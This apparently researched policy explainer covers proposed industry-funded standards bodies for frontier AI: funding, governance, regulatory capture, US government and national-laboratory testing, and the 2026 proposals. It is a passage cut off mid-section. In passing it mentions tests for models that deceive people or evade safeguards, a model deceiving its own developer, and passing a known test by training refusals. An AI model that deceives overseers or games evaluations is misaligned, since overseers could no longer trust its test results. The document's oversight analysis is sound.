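# Industry-funded standards bodies for frontier AI: designs, precedents and arguments

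## What an industry-funded standards body is and why one is proposed for frontier AI

A standards body writes the requirements a product or firm should meet, and an industry-funded one gets its budget from the firms it covers. The United States has several. Stockbrokers pay for the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices them under a federal agency's supervision. The companies that run nuclear power plants set up their own body after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

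In 2026 the idea moved from policy papers into the plans of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time (frontier models). Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, called in July for a body modeled on FINRA, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). By mid-September OpenAI had confirmed that it was working on a standards body with other leading frontier developers, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Very little about what such a body would do can be inferred from the term "standards body".

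### Five jobs under one name

People use "standards body" for organisations that do one or more of five jobs: writing standards, testing products against them, certifying the products that pass, investigating accidents and breaches, and punishing firms that break the rules.

A hypothetical case in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) involves most of them. A frontier developer builds a model that scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk. The developer must then submit results from further tests before release. If the results are poor, it must reduce the danger or hold the model back. If it releases the model without finishing the process, the body can suspend the model and fine the company. For this to work, someone has to set the threshold, run the tests, decide whether the results are good enough and, before any fine,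 find out that the company skipped a step. Thomas would put most of this work in one organisation.

Other proposals would divide the work among several bodies. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) would assign standard-setting, evaluation, the licensing of evaluators and the handling of money to separately governed bodies, and would bar the licensing body from doing evaluations itself. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) would separate safety specifications, shared testing equipment and evaluation, each with a different source of funding. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which is about outside auditors of AI companies, proposes an oversight body to inspect those auditors.

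The division matters because industry money can cause different problems at each stage. A company that funds the drafting of a standard may bias what counts as safe for everyone, though outsiders can read and criticize the text. When a company pays for its own test, the result may be lenient and rest on evidence that outsiders never see.

### Four design choices

Any such body can be described by who pays for it, who governs it, what powers it has and what ties it to the state.

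A standards body can be funded by voluntary dues, a fee for each test, a levy (a compulsory charge set by law or by a government supervisor) or the taxpayer. Kalkar and colleagues collect working examples, several of which combine these sources. Clothing brands that voluntarily sign the International Accord on factory safety pay on a sliding scale. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a financial firm at the firm's expense, and either the regulator or the firm picks the reviewer. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions, but the trust still depends on Meta for later top-ups. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from both the US government and vehicle makers.

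Whether a company can stop paying and whether it chooses who judges it probably matter more than how much it pays. In September 2026 several AI companies joined a voluntary White House accord under which, President Trump told reporters, they would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). In December the six signatories agreed that each would hire an external auditor by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. This arrangement resembles the issuer-pays model in credit ratings, in which the firm being rated chooses and pays the rating agency.

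A standards body usually has a governing board. The first thing to check is how the seats are split between member firms and independent governors, who have no material business tie to the regulated firms. How governors are appointed and removed matters as much as how many seats each group holds. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which outlines an independent panel to examine who controls AI companies, bases its independence test on who can remove members and who pays them.

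A standards body's powers can range from publishing advice to shutting a firm out of the market. A less visible power is access to the models themselves. Nguyen and colleagues point out that outside evaluators now see frontier models at each company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. Under those terms, even an independent evaluator may see only what the company shows it.

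Industry standards bodies can be ranked roughly by how closely they are tied to the state. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body through which an industry writes and enforces rules for its own members. In a supervised SRO, a government agency (the supervisor) can approve, change or overturn the SRO's rules and penalties.

| Form | Usual source of money | Who governs | Powers | Tie to the state |
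|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade association | Voluntary dues | Member firms | Advice, shared research | None |
| Unsupervised SRO | Dues or fees | Member firms, sometimes with outsiders | Rules for those who join | None, or informal |
| Supervised SRO | Compulsory fees | Industry and independent governors | Rules, inspections, fines, bans | A supervisor can overrule it; law may compel membership |
| Government agency | Taxes or a levy | Public officials | Those the law grants | Part of the state |

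The Frontier Model Forum, to which most leading developers belong, is near the top of the table. Thomas regards it as an early-stage SRO that lacks statutory authority, mandatory membership and government oversight. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that a voluntary body can bind its members but not a company that stays out, or someone who modifies an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run). The three companies' own plan would also begin without government oversight, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

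American law constrains the arrangements in the lower half of the table too. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, private bodies may not exercise government power without real government control, so Thomas gives a federal supervisor the final say over rules and penalties.

The table's categories overlap in practice, because a government regulator may rely on texts that companies helped to write. In the European Union, public authorities enforce the AI Act, but technical standards and codes of practice turn its broad requirements into concrete duties. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that industry plays a substantial part in shaping both.

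### The problem such a body is meant to solve

The main argument for such a body is that competition discourages safety work. Thomas reasons that a developer that spends longer on safety releases later, loses customers and may then lose the investors who would have paid for its next model. Hassabis has also blamed a commercial and geopolitical race for worsening the risks, as Semafor reported in *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

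A small game between two developers, A and B, shows the trap. Each decides whether to finish a long safety test before release or skip it. The numbers are invented and rank each firm's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Each cell lists A's result first.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A skips** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by skipping, because skipping lets it reach customers first. If B skips, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by skipping. A therefore does better by skipping whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both skip and get 2, although both would get 3 if they both tested. Economists call this a collective action problem, and it can arise even when neither firm is reckless.

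Now suppose that a standards body imposes a 2-point fine on any firm that skips the test. A firm that skips now gets 2 if its rival tests and 0 if its rival skips, while a firm that tests still gets 3 and 1, so both firms test. Any fine above 1 point would have the same effect, provided it applies to both firms. If B never joined the body, A would test and get 1, while B would skip and get 4. This is why Thomas insists on compulsory membership. He also wants a statute because rivals who coordinate on safety among themselves may face antitrust problems.

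It is unclear how well the game fits the real industry. Thomas supports it with two episodes. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new releases and pointed to competitors who were "blazing ahead", and OpenAI cut the time it spent on testing before release. These episodes are significant evidence, but a company that weakens a promise has a strong motive to blame its rivals. The game may also fit poorly if customers would leave a firm after a visible accident, because careful testing might then pay for itself.

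A more basic limit is that the cells include only the firms' gains and losses, not the public's losses from a dangerous release. Two firms left to agree on a test would look for one that suits them both, and it could well be less strict than the public would choose. A standards body can therefore stop the race between companies and still set standards that are too low.

Four further arguments support slightly different conclusions. The first is that rule-writers need knowledge only developers have, because the details of training data, training methods and safety tests are company secrets or have never been written down. Thomas would therefore have developers lend researchers to the committees that write audit rules. This supports giving industry a role but not necessarily votes, since many choices in AI regulation depend more on values than on technique, as Hadfield and Clark (2023) argue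 in *Regulatory Markets*.

Government salary limits also make it hard to hire people whom frontier developers want. A private body can pay market wages, and Kalkar and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to exempt the body that licenses evaluators from public salary caps. This supports placing the body outside the civil service, but it doesn't require industry funding, because public money could fund such a body.

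Another argument for such a body is that it could update rules faster than government can. Hadfield and Clark use the term "pacing problem" for the lag of political governance behind industry innovation. Thomas observes that rules written for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would have needed substantial revision for its successor, GPT-4. Making the body private would not be enough to remove the lag, since ordinary technical standards take years to update while AI changes within months, as *Frontier AI Auditing* notes. To speed up updates, Thomas proposes that small changes, such as a new version of a test, take effect at once, and that the supervisor have a period in which to suspend them.

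The last argument is that some of the feared harms would be irreversible. A court can award damages after an accident, but damages are little use after a catastrophe, so Thomas wants models to be tested for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release, which is called pre-deployment evaluation.

### Regulatory capture and its channels

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the firms it oversees instead of the public. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use the term only when a policy outcome goes against the public interest and industry influence brought it about. Influence alone is not capture and can be useful, as when a company engineer explains to a regulator why a test fails.

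In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established firms welcome strict rules because the rules keep newcomers out. In 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues held with AI policy experts in early 2024, the majority instead feared rules that were too weak, or none at all, though most did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. Both outcomes arise because a few companies have a great deal at stake and the means to press their case, while the public's interest is spread thinly over millions of people. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that fast innovation and unequal information make the imbalance worse.

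Regulatory capture can happen without corruption, and government agencies are vulnerable to it too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central AI regulator would also face pressure from other groups whose livelihoods AI threatens, such as lawyers and media companies. It is therefore more useful to compare a private body with a realistic government agency than with an ideal one.

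Money is the most obvious way industry can influence its evaluators and standards bodies. Kalkar and colleagues argue that when developers can shop around, evaluators have a reason to be lenient to win repeat business. Wei and colleagues list only one remedy for the capture of private auditors and standards bodies, funding from outside the industry.

Thomas would give every member firm a board seat and add independent directors whose appointment the supervisor must approve. But an independent majority may not stay independent. Nguyen and colleagues describe a worry about "composition drift", in which the outside members' conflicts of interest change over time and the board's attention moves away from the public.

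Staff carry influence between companies and regulators even when nobody intends it. Both recruit from the same small pool, which *Both eyes open* (2023) suggests can lead to group-think about what the risks are. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) found 249 instances of capture mechanisms in 100 news articles, 10 of which were cases of people moving between public office and companies. The count confirms that this channel of influence exists, but it cannot show how common the practice is, because the articles were a selected sample and the two readers of each article, before discussion, had chosen identical labels for only 21 of the 100. A standards body that paid market wages and borrowed company researchers to close its knowledge gap would be more exposed to this influence.

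A company can also exert influence before anyone votes by controlling information. It can withhold a result or release only the favorable part, and it can propose the measurements that everyone else then adopts. Interviewees raised this kind of agenda-setting in 15 of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, more often than any other form of influence.

Finally, someone has to decide who counts as a member. That decision determines who is bound by the rules and often who votes on them. Birhane and colleagues list setting standards in consortia that exclude other affected groups as a mechanism of capture. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reports the fear that start-ups and open-source developers would struggle with a certification process that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have the lawyers and staff to handle. Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing,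 so compliance costs add little to the barrier to entry. This answer is reasonable for a direct rival of those companies, but weaker for a smaller developer if the membership threshold later drops.

### The case for and against industry money

Supporters of industry funding argue that it is fair for frontier developers, rather than taxpayers, to pay for checking the risk, because developers create it and profit from it. Thomas adds that fees would free the body from yearly votes in Congress and let it compete for staff. Precedents in finance, nuclear power and aviation can show whether industry-funded bodies hired better people and updated their rules faster than public agencies did. They can also show whether firms shared things with these bodies that they would have kept from a government inspector, and whether the money kept coming after a body angered the firms that supplied it.

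Opponents doubt that a standards body can judge the companies that fund it, but they disagree about why. Nguyen and colleagues object to the source of the money, at least when standards are being written. They argue that AI companies' money should not influence that process and that industry should pay for shared testing equipment instead. Kalkar and colleagues object to companies' control, so they would legally require companies to pay into a common fund but give them no say over who evaluates them or what the evaluator finds. If control is the problem, a well-designed levy should produce tougher judgments than fees that a firm can take elsewhere, whereas if the source of the money is the problem, judgments should stay lenient even when payment is compulsory.

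## Government testing of frontier models: CAISI and the national laboratories

The US government already tests some frontier models before their release, at public expense and with the developers' consent. A new standards body would have to join this arrangement or replace it. Civilian testing is the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The intelligence agencies and the national laboratories, government research sites that mostly belong to the Department of Energy, run the tests that require classified information.

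### CAISI's agreements, tests and budget

The Biden administration founded the unit in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and turned its work toward national security and foreign models. The name changed again after President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in late September (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). NIST now describes the unit's duties in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Most writing about the unit uses the older name, CAISI.

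CAISI leads the government's unclassified tests of whether AI systems could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also compares American and foreign models, looks for backdoors in the foreign ones, and helps industry write voluntary standards.

CAISI gets access to unreleased American models through agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, in 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their terms to fit the Trump administration's AI plan, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed its description of the three new agreements from its website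 without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

The public can see only part of the testing. NIST lists four assessments of Chinese models or groups of models: an early one of several DeepSeek models, then DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. These models are open-weight, so CAISI needs nobody's permission to test them or publish the results. It does not have the same freedom with unreleased American models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about tests. NIST's list includes only a few tests of unreleased American models, among them a joint pre-deployment test with Britain's AI institute from before the 2025 renaming.

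Even what CAISI publishes depends on political approval. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. US Senator Budd wrote to two White House officials about this in *CAISI Letter* (2026). CAISI has since published an assessment of GLM-5.3, which was released in August, so the stop did not last, at least for Chinese models.

CAISI has about $15 million for fiscal year 2026. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, $10 million comes from Congress and the rest is half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total, so CAISI's whole budget would cover about 43 of them, with nothing left for computing. According to Transformer, the British institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff.

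The White House has asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI for 2027. IFP estimates that $26 million would pay for a minimal version of the unit and that $84 million would cover every task the administration has assigned to it. IFP campaigns for a bigger CAISI, but the gap between the request and the larger estimate is too wide to be explained by that alone.

CAISI cannot block a release or compel a developer to hand over a model. Neither the government nor the companies have a legal duty to act on its findings. It is also vulnerable to intervention by the White House, which in April removed its newly chosen head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days.

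Transformer points to one sign that CAISI's tests change little. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for their mid-2026 models credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and credit CAISI with none. That may be because CAISI found less, or because it passed on findings that the companies could not publish.

### The June 2026 order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. The White House responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order created a second testing channel, concerned with cyber abilities and run largely by security agencies.

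Under the order, agencies develop classified tests, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and may work with the government to choose those partners. Because the 30 days come before the release to partners, the public could wait longer, although news reports often describe the period as a window before public release.

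Every step is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service identifies three possible gaps: a major developer could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the danger. It also notes that the order provides no new funding. NIST, and therefore CAISI, has only a consulting role.

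The administration finalised the tests at the start of August but would not explain how it would measure models or report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). It presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others at the White House that week (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). A coalition of advocacy groups asked for the framework's release (ARI, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*). Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) complained that outsiders still did not know in mid-October which models the framework covered or who could read it. A developer outside the meetings therefore cannot prepare for the tests, and a private standards body could not align its own tests with them.

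### The interventions against Anthropic and OpenAI

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used government power outside the voluntary scheme to apply export controls to Mythos and to Fable, the publicly available version of the same model. Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but it led Anthropic to withdraw both models from everyone. Access returned on July 1.

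On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company said that such a process should not become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8, news came that the administration had approved a broad launch.

Critics called this unofficial licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI could hardly refuse after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. Adam Conner, who wrote it and the October complaint about the unpublished framework, worries most about favouritism, because without public rules a president could hold back one company's model while letting through a rival's, or give early access to political allies. *What Should Be Done* (2026),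 from FAI, a think tank on the right, reached the same conclusion in June, as did the journalist Timothy Lee in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026).

The legal background partly supports them. According to Just Security, the administration would have needed an existing statutory power or a new law to impose mandatory licensing lawfully. The order's disclaimer therefore gave up no power that the president clearly had. Export controls, which are an existing power, stopped a release without any licensing law.

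However, two cases in one month are weak evidence of a standing system. Conner himself concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The critics' objections to the procedure are stronger. Nobody published a standard that Fable had failed or the test results that led to the decision, and no court or outside panel reviewed the decision before the model became unavailable.

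CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the ban, but it had little to do with the outcome, which Transformer attributes to a contest among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. A private standards body could end up in the same position. Even if its tests were excellent and a developer passed them all, officials could still stop the release for reasons the body never learned. Unless a law tied the government's power over releases to the body's findings, passing would be worth less to a developer than the proposals assume.

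Intelligence agencies have also become more involved. Defense One (2026) reported that in August an NSA official spoke of "a lot of conversations happening amongst industry", especially at frontier developers. The official did not name the companies or say whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model. In October Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

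### What the national laboratories add

Suppose a tester asks a model how to shape a component of a nuclear weapon, and the model gives a detailed answer. Most evaluators could not tell whether the answer is right, because the correct one is secret. They might raise an alarm over a confident but wrong answer, or miss a correct detail that looks unimportant. A good question can itself reveal sensitive information, because it shows which step a weapon-builder would find hard. Grading such a test therefore requires people who know the answer and a place where they can record it securely.

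Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes them as possible sites for classified evaluations, with secure facilities and deep knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The department's 17 laboratories also have some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, which were the first to host frontier models in classified settings.

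The June order gave the Energy Department no tasks, but a companion memorandum on AI in national security gave it some, including work on high-security computing centres and an AI "test range". The department was already part of a testing taskforce that CAISI leads. Ten laboratories joined when the taskforce launched in November 2024, and by May 2026 it drew on more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

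A project between the NNSA and Anthropic shows how secret knowledge can improve a commercial product. It began in 2024, when NNSA specialists tried to get dangerous nuclear information from Anthropic's Claude models in a classified computing environment. The partners then set out to build a classifier, a program to tell dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones about power stations, medicine or history. The NNSA could not give the company weapons secrets, and Anthropic did not want to give the government its users' conversations.

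To solve this, the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a secrecy level low enough for Anthropic's engineers to read. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and generated several hundred artificial conversations to test it. In August 2025 the company reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the artificial weapons conversations and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones. It also began running the classifier on some real traffic, where conversations about Middle East news set off false alarms that a further round of review had to clear.

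A miss rate of about one in twenty is good for a first version, although invented conversations are probably easier to sort than real ones in which someone is hiding their purpose. The method matters more to a standards body than the score. The government described a danger without revealing the secret behind it, and a company's engineers turned the description into working software. But this involved one willing developer and one narrow subject, and outsiders still cannot read what the NNSA's specialists found when they attacked the models.

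### Could a private body buy laboratory work?

The government owns the national laboratories, and contractors run all but one of them. A company formed by the research institute Battelle and two university systems runs Los Alamos, for example, and a subsidiary of Honeywell runs Sandia. The Energy Department reimburses the contractor's approved costs and pays a fee, usually tied in part to a yearly performance review. It can also put the contract out to new bidders. Because staff work for the contractor, the laboratories have more freedom over pay than a government agency has.

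Companies and non-profits can pay for laboratory work through the Department of Energy's Strategic Partnership Projects. They cover the full cost, normally in advance. The department must approve each project, and checks that the work suits the laboratory, will not delay government programmes and will not put the laboratory in direct competition with private firms. Alternatively, a laboratory and a partner can sign a cooperative research agreement, under which both contribute staff or equipment and the partner can add money. CAISI has signed an agreement of this kind with OpenMined, a non-profit.

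An industry-funded standards body could therefore probably buy tests from a laboratory. The rule on competition would steer it toward work that only a laboratory can do, such as grading answers about weapons, and away from routine tests that private evaluators sell. The body's payments would create little of the dependence that worries critics of industry funding, because a weapons laboratory gets most of its money from the government and could easily absorb the loss of one customer. The laboratories are not entirely disinterested, though, since they use the companies' models in their own research.

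Paying for a test would not entitle the payer to read a classified result, because access to classified information requires a clearance and an official need to know. Information about nuclear weapons design is a special case because it counts as secret under the Atomic Energy Act from the moment it exists. The government has long held that this applies even when a private person produces the information, so a model's answer could count as secret before anyone had decided to classify it.

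### Secret results and a new target for spies

Nguyen and colleagues observe in their article for the Council on Foreign Relations that no examination by FINRA, the brokers' regulator, has produced information that was a national security asset. A frontier AI body would produce such findings quickly. If it handled them too much like an intelligence service, it would become an extension of one, without the usual protections. If it avoided such findings, dangerous abilities would go unexamined, and the United States might learn of them from an adversary.

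Nguyen and colleagues also recommend placing a small group of people with clearances inside the intelligence community. The group would share what the government knows about threats to help evaluators improve their tests, but the government would not write the tests. Findings would go into three tiers, set before there are any secret results, because secrecy tends to spread without set limits.

Take an invented case in which a test shows that a model can seize control of equipment used in electricity substations.

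| Tier | Who sees it | What it would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified rating | Everyone | The model crossed the danger threshold for cyberattacks |
| Developer-confidential finding | The developer and the standards body | The kinds of request that worked and the safeguards that failed |
| Classified detail | People with clearances | The weakness in the equipment and the working attack |

The scheme gives the public a rating and the developer something to fix, without publishing instructions for an attack. The NNSA project suggests that the middle tier can work, since its list of warning signs served much the same purpose. But the tiers keep information less separate than they seem to. The developer has the model and can repeat the test, so its engineers may rediscover the classified detail in their normal work. Foreign spies can also learn from a bad public rating which model is worth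 stealing.

Nguyen and colleagues leave open the harder problem of who would assign a result to a tier or hear an appeal. If an intelligence agency made these decisions alone, it could suppress a finding that embarrassed the government or a favoured company. This is a practical concern because in 2026 the same administration halted CAISI's reports and kept its testing framework private. Written criteria, a deadline for each decision and a reviewer outside the agency would help. The public rating should come out even when everything behind it stays secret.

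Officials who share information to help evaluators design a test can also easily end up dictating what it covers. If they tell evaluators that a foreign group is trying to obtain a particular pathogen, the next test will be about that pathogen. Over time, the body could come to rely on the government's tips to choose what it looks for, and it might neglect dangers that no intelligence agency tracks, such as a model that deceives its own developer. Reserving part of the testing budget for subjects the body picks itself would be a simple safeguard.

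In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's plan for a stronger CAISI, Khan (2026) finds that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use secret information in model tests do not yet exist in usable form. Getting intelligence to the testers may be harder than gathering it. The agencies are also stretched. According to Horizon, the federal cybersecurity agency that co-leads the new classified tests has lost about a third of its staff in a year.

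Sorting results into tiers does not protect against espionage. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets. A thief might take the models, the credentials for accessing them, or records of how to make each one misbehave. The Congressional Research Service raises a similar concern about model details collected in federal systems.

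The risk of model theft depends on where the tests run. If evaluators query a model through the developer's own service, the model stays with the developer, and a break-in at the standards body would expose only credentials and records. But the developer could then see the questions, so this method can't be used for secret tests. Classified tests need a copy of the model at a secure government site, and each copy adds to the risk of theft. It would probably be safest for the private body to run unclassified tests remotely and never hold a model, while a national laboratory ran the secret tests on its own machines and reported a rating. The private body would then have to publish verdicts on the most serious dangers, even though most of its staff could not check those verdicts.

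## The 2026 proposals for a federally supervised body

Most plans for a permanent American body to examine frontier models came out in June and July 2026, in the same weeks as the government's interventions against Anthropic and OpenAI. The plans call for someone other than the developer to examine a frontier model before release, but they differ on whether the examiner should be private, who should pay for it and whether a bad result should stop the release.

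The plan that drew the widest support came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. On July 14, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposed that the United States set up a "Standards Body" modeled on FINRA, under federal oversight. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the plan and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk spoke favorably of it. Even David Sacks, a Trump adviser who generally opposes technology regulation, thought the idea better than direct government regulation.

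### What Hassabis proposed

Hassabis wants most of the body's funding to come from industry. He expects the sum to be large, because the body would compete with frontier developers for staff and would need computing power for large-scale tests. He doesn't say how much it would need, how companies would divide the bill or what would happen if one stopped paying.

The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, but the essay does not specify how many. Hassabis went further in his interview with Axios, describing a board with an independent majority that would include winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour) alongside people from industry and government. Neither the essay nor the interview specifies who would appoint the members or could remove them.

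A model would count as frontier-class if it scored above certain thresholds on benchmarks, or standard tests, that the body would choose and keep updating. Because this definition depends on what a model can do instead of how much computing went into it, it would cover a dangerous model trained with little computing power and exempt most start-ups and academics. But someone has to run the tests to find out whether a model qualifies, and a developer that runs them itself may prefer a low score. Hassabis expects developers to want frontier status, and told Axios it would be a "prestige kind of asset". That is plausible while the status brings only encouragement to publish technical details, vet key staff and fund safety research, but less so once it can delay a launch.

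At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. In the essay 30 days is the maximum, not the minimum as Kahn describes it, so a developer that handed over its model two days before launch would still be taking part. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the US market. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests had met that standard, or by when. Companies that preferred the voluntary stage could prolong it by disputing the tests.

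The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other high-risk fields. Some would look for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. The body would revise the tests perhaps every quarter, at first in consultation with the developers. Eventually it would write "held-out" tests, which developers never see in advance. If a developer knew the 200 questions in a biology test, it could pass by training its model to refuse them, even if the model still answered similar questions. Testing the model on secret questions would reveal this. But the secret tests come late in Hassabis's plan, so developers could have helped to write the tests used to decide whether the system is ready to become compulsory. The body would also need new questions after any test it ran through a developer's own service, since the developer would have seen the old ones.

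The body's most far-reaching power, which the proposal covers in one clause, would be to coordinate a slowdown in development among the frontier developers if the situation became serious enough. This would directly address the race between companies, since each could slow down knowing that its rivals were doing the same. But antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Hassabis does not explain who would call for a slowdown, what evidence would justify it, whether a company could refuse or how the slowdown would end. He would apply the tests to foreign models sold in the United States, but the body could hardly slow the work of a developer in China.

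The essay also doesn't name a supervising agency, set penalties or include an appeals process. It doesn't specify whether the results would be public. Because it ties review to release, it leaves out models that a company uses only internally.

### Google's FARO and the Treasury plan

Google had published its own version, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), nearly three weeks earlier. The paper proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, which the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could supervise. FARO's board would mix independent directors with industry representatives, and the organization could pay market salaries to staff with security clearances.

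The FARO would start with developers' procedures. Each developer would publish a safety framework describing the dangers it looks for and what it does when it finds them. A professional audit firm would check once a year whether the company had followed its framework, and the company would attest to the FARO before each major release that it had. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, describes the audits as voluntary. Developers might later have to submit the models themselves to outside examination, but only once agreed technical standards existed.

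To protect companies, Google asks that auditors work from a fixed set of documents, that a company be able to correct problems before the report becomes final, and that the final report go to the FARO in confidence. Trade secrets justify some of this, but an auditor with a fixed set of documents can't follow a lead into other files, and the public would never learn that an audit had gone badly. Khan points out that the yearly audits in OpenAI's plan would measure a company against its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework would pass easily. Google's proposal has the same weakness.

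Google would at first require developers to join if they have used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training, on one model. NIST or the FARO would then replace this threshold with a measure of what a model can do. Google cites FINRA, the electricity industry's reliability body and the American Medical Association as precedents. The first two fit its description of a private regulator under a government veto, but the American Medical Association does not, because doctors don't have to join it and state boards license them.

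The white paper reserves the new regulator for frontier models and leaves chatbots, copyright and children's safety to existing law, with some amendments. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that this division lets Google influence which harms lawmakers treat as special. Khan makes a similar point about OpenAI's plan, in which "safety" covers catastrophes but not privacy, discrimination or fraud. She concedes that a body with fewer risks to examine is in principle easier to run. That seems right, as long as Congress does not treat the new body as a reason not to address the other harms.

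Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar regulator. According to the version in Claims Journal (2026), the regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, and would let Wall Street and Silicon Valley set safety standards jointly. Banks wanted protection from AI-assisted hacking, and AI companies wanted something more predictable than sudden export controls. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it. It was unclear how the body would raise money, what it would test and what the SEC would do.

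Kahn says the SEC was chosen because it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to supervise SROs. This is wrong, because Congress has set up similar arrangements under other agencies for futures trading, electricity and horse racing. The SEC's authority also concerns securities markets, so it would probably need a new law before it could supervise the testing of AI models. The plan kept changing. A draft executive order for an AI self-regulatory organisation circulated in the administration and then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. By mid-September Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, was describing a version that would report to a Treasury official.

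### Thomas's detailed design

The fullest account of how such a body could work is *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), a July 30 article in the legal journal *Lawfare*. It revises several parts of Mark Thomas's April proposal for a supervised SRO for AI.

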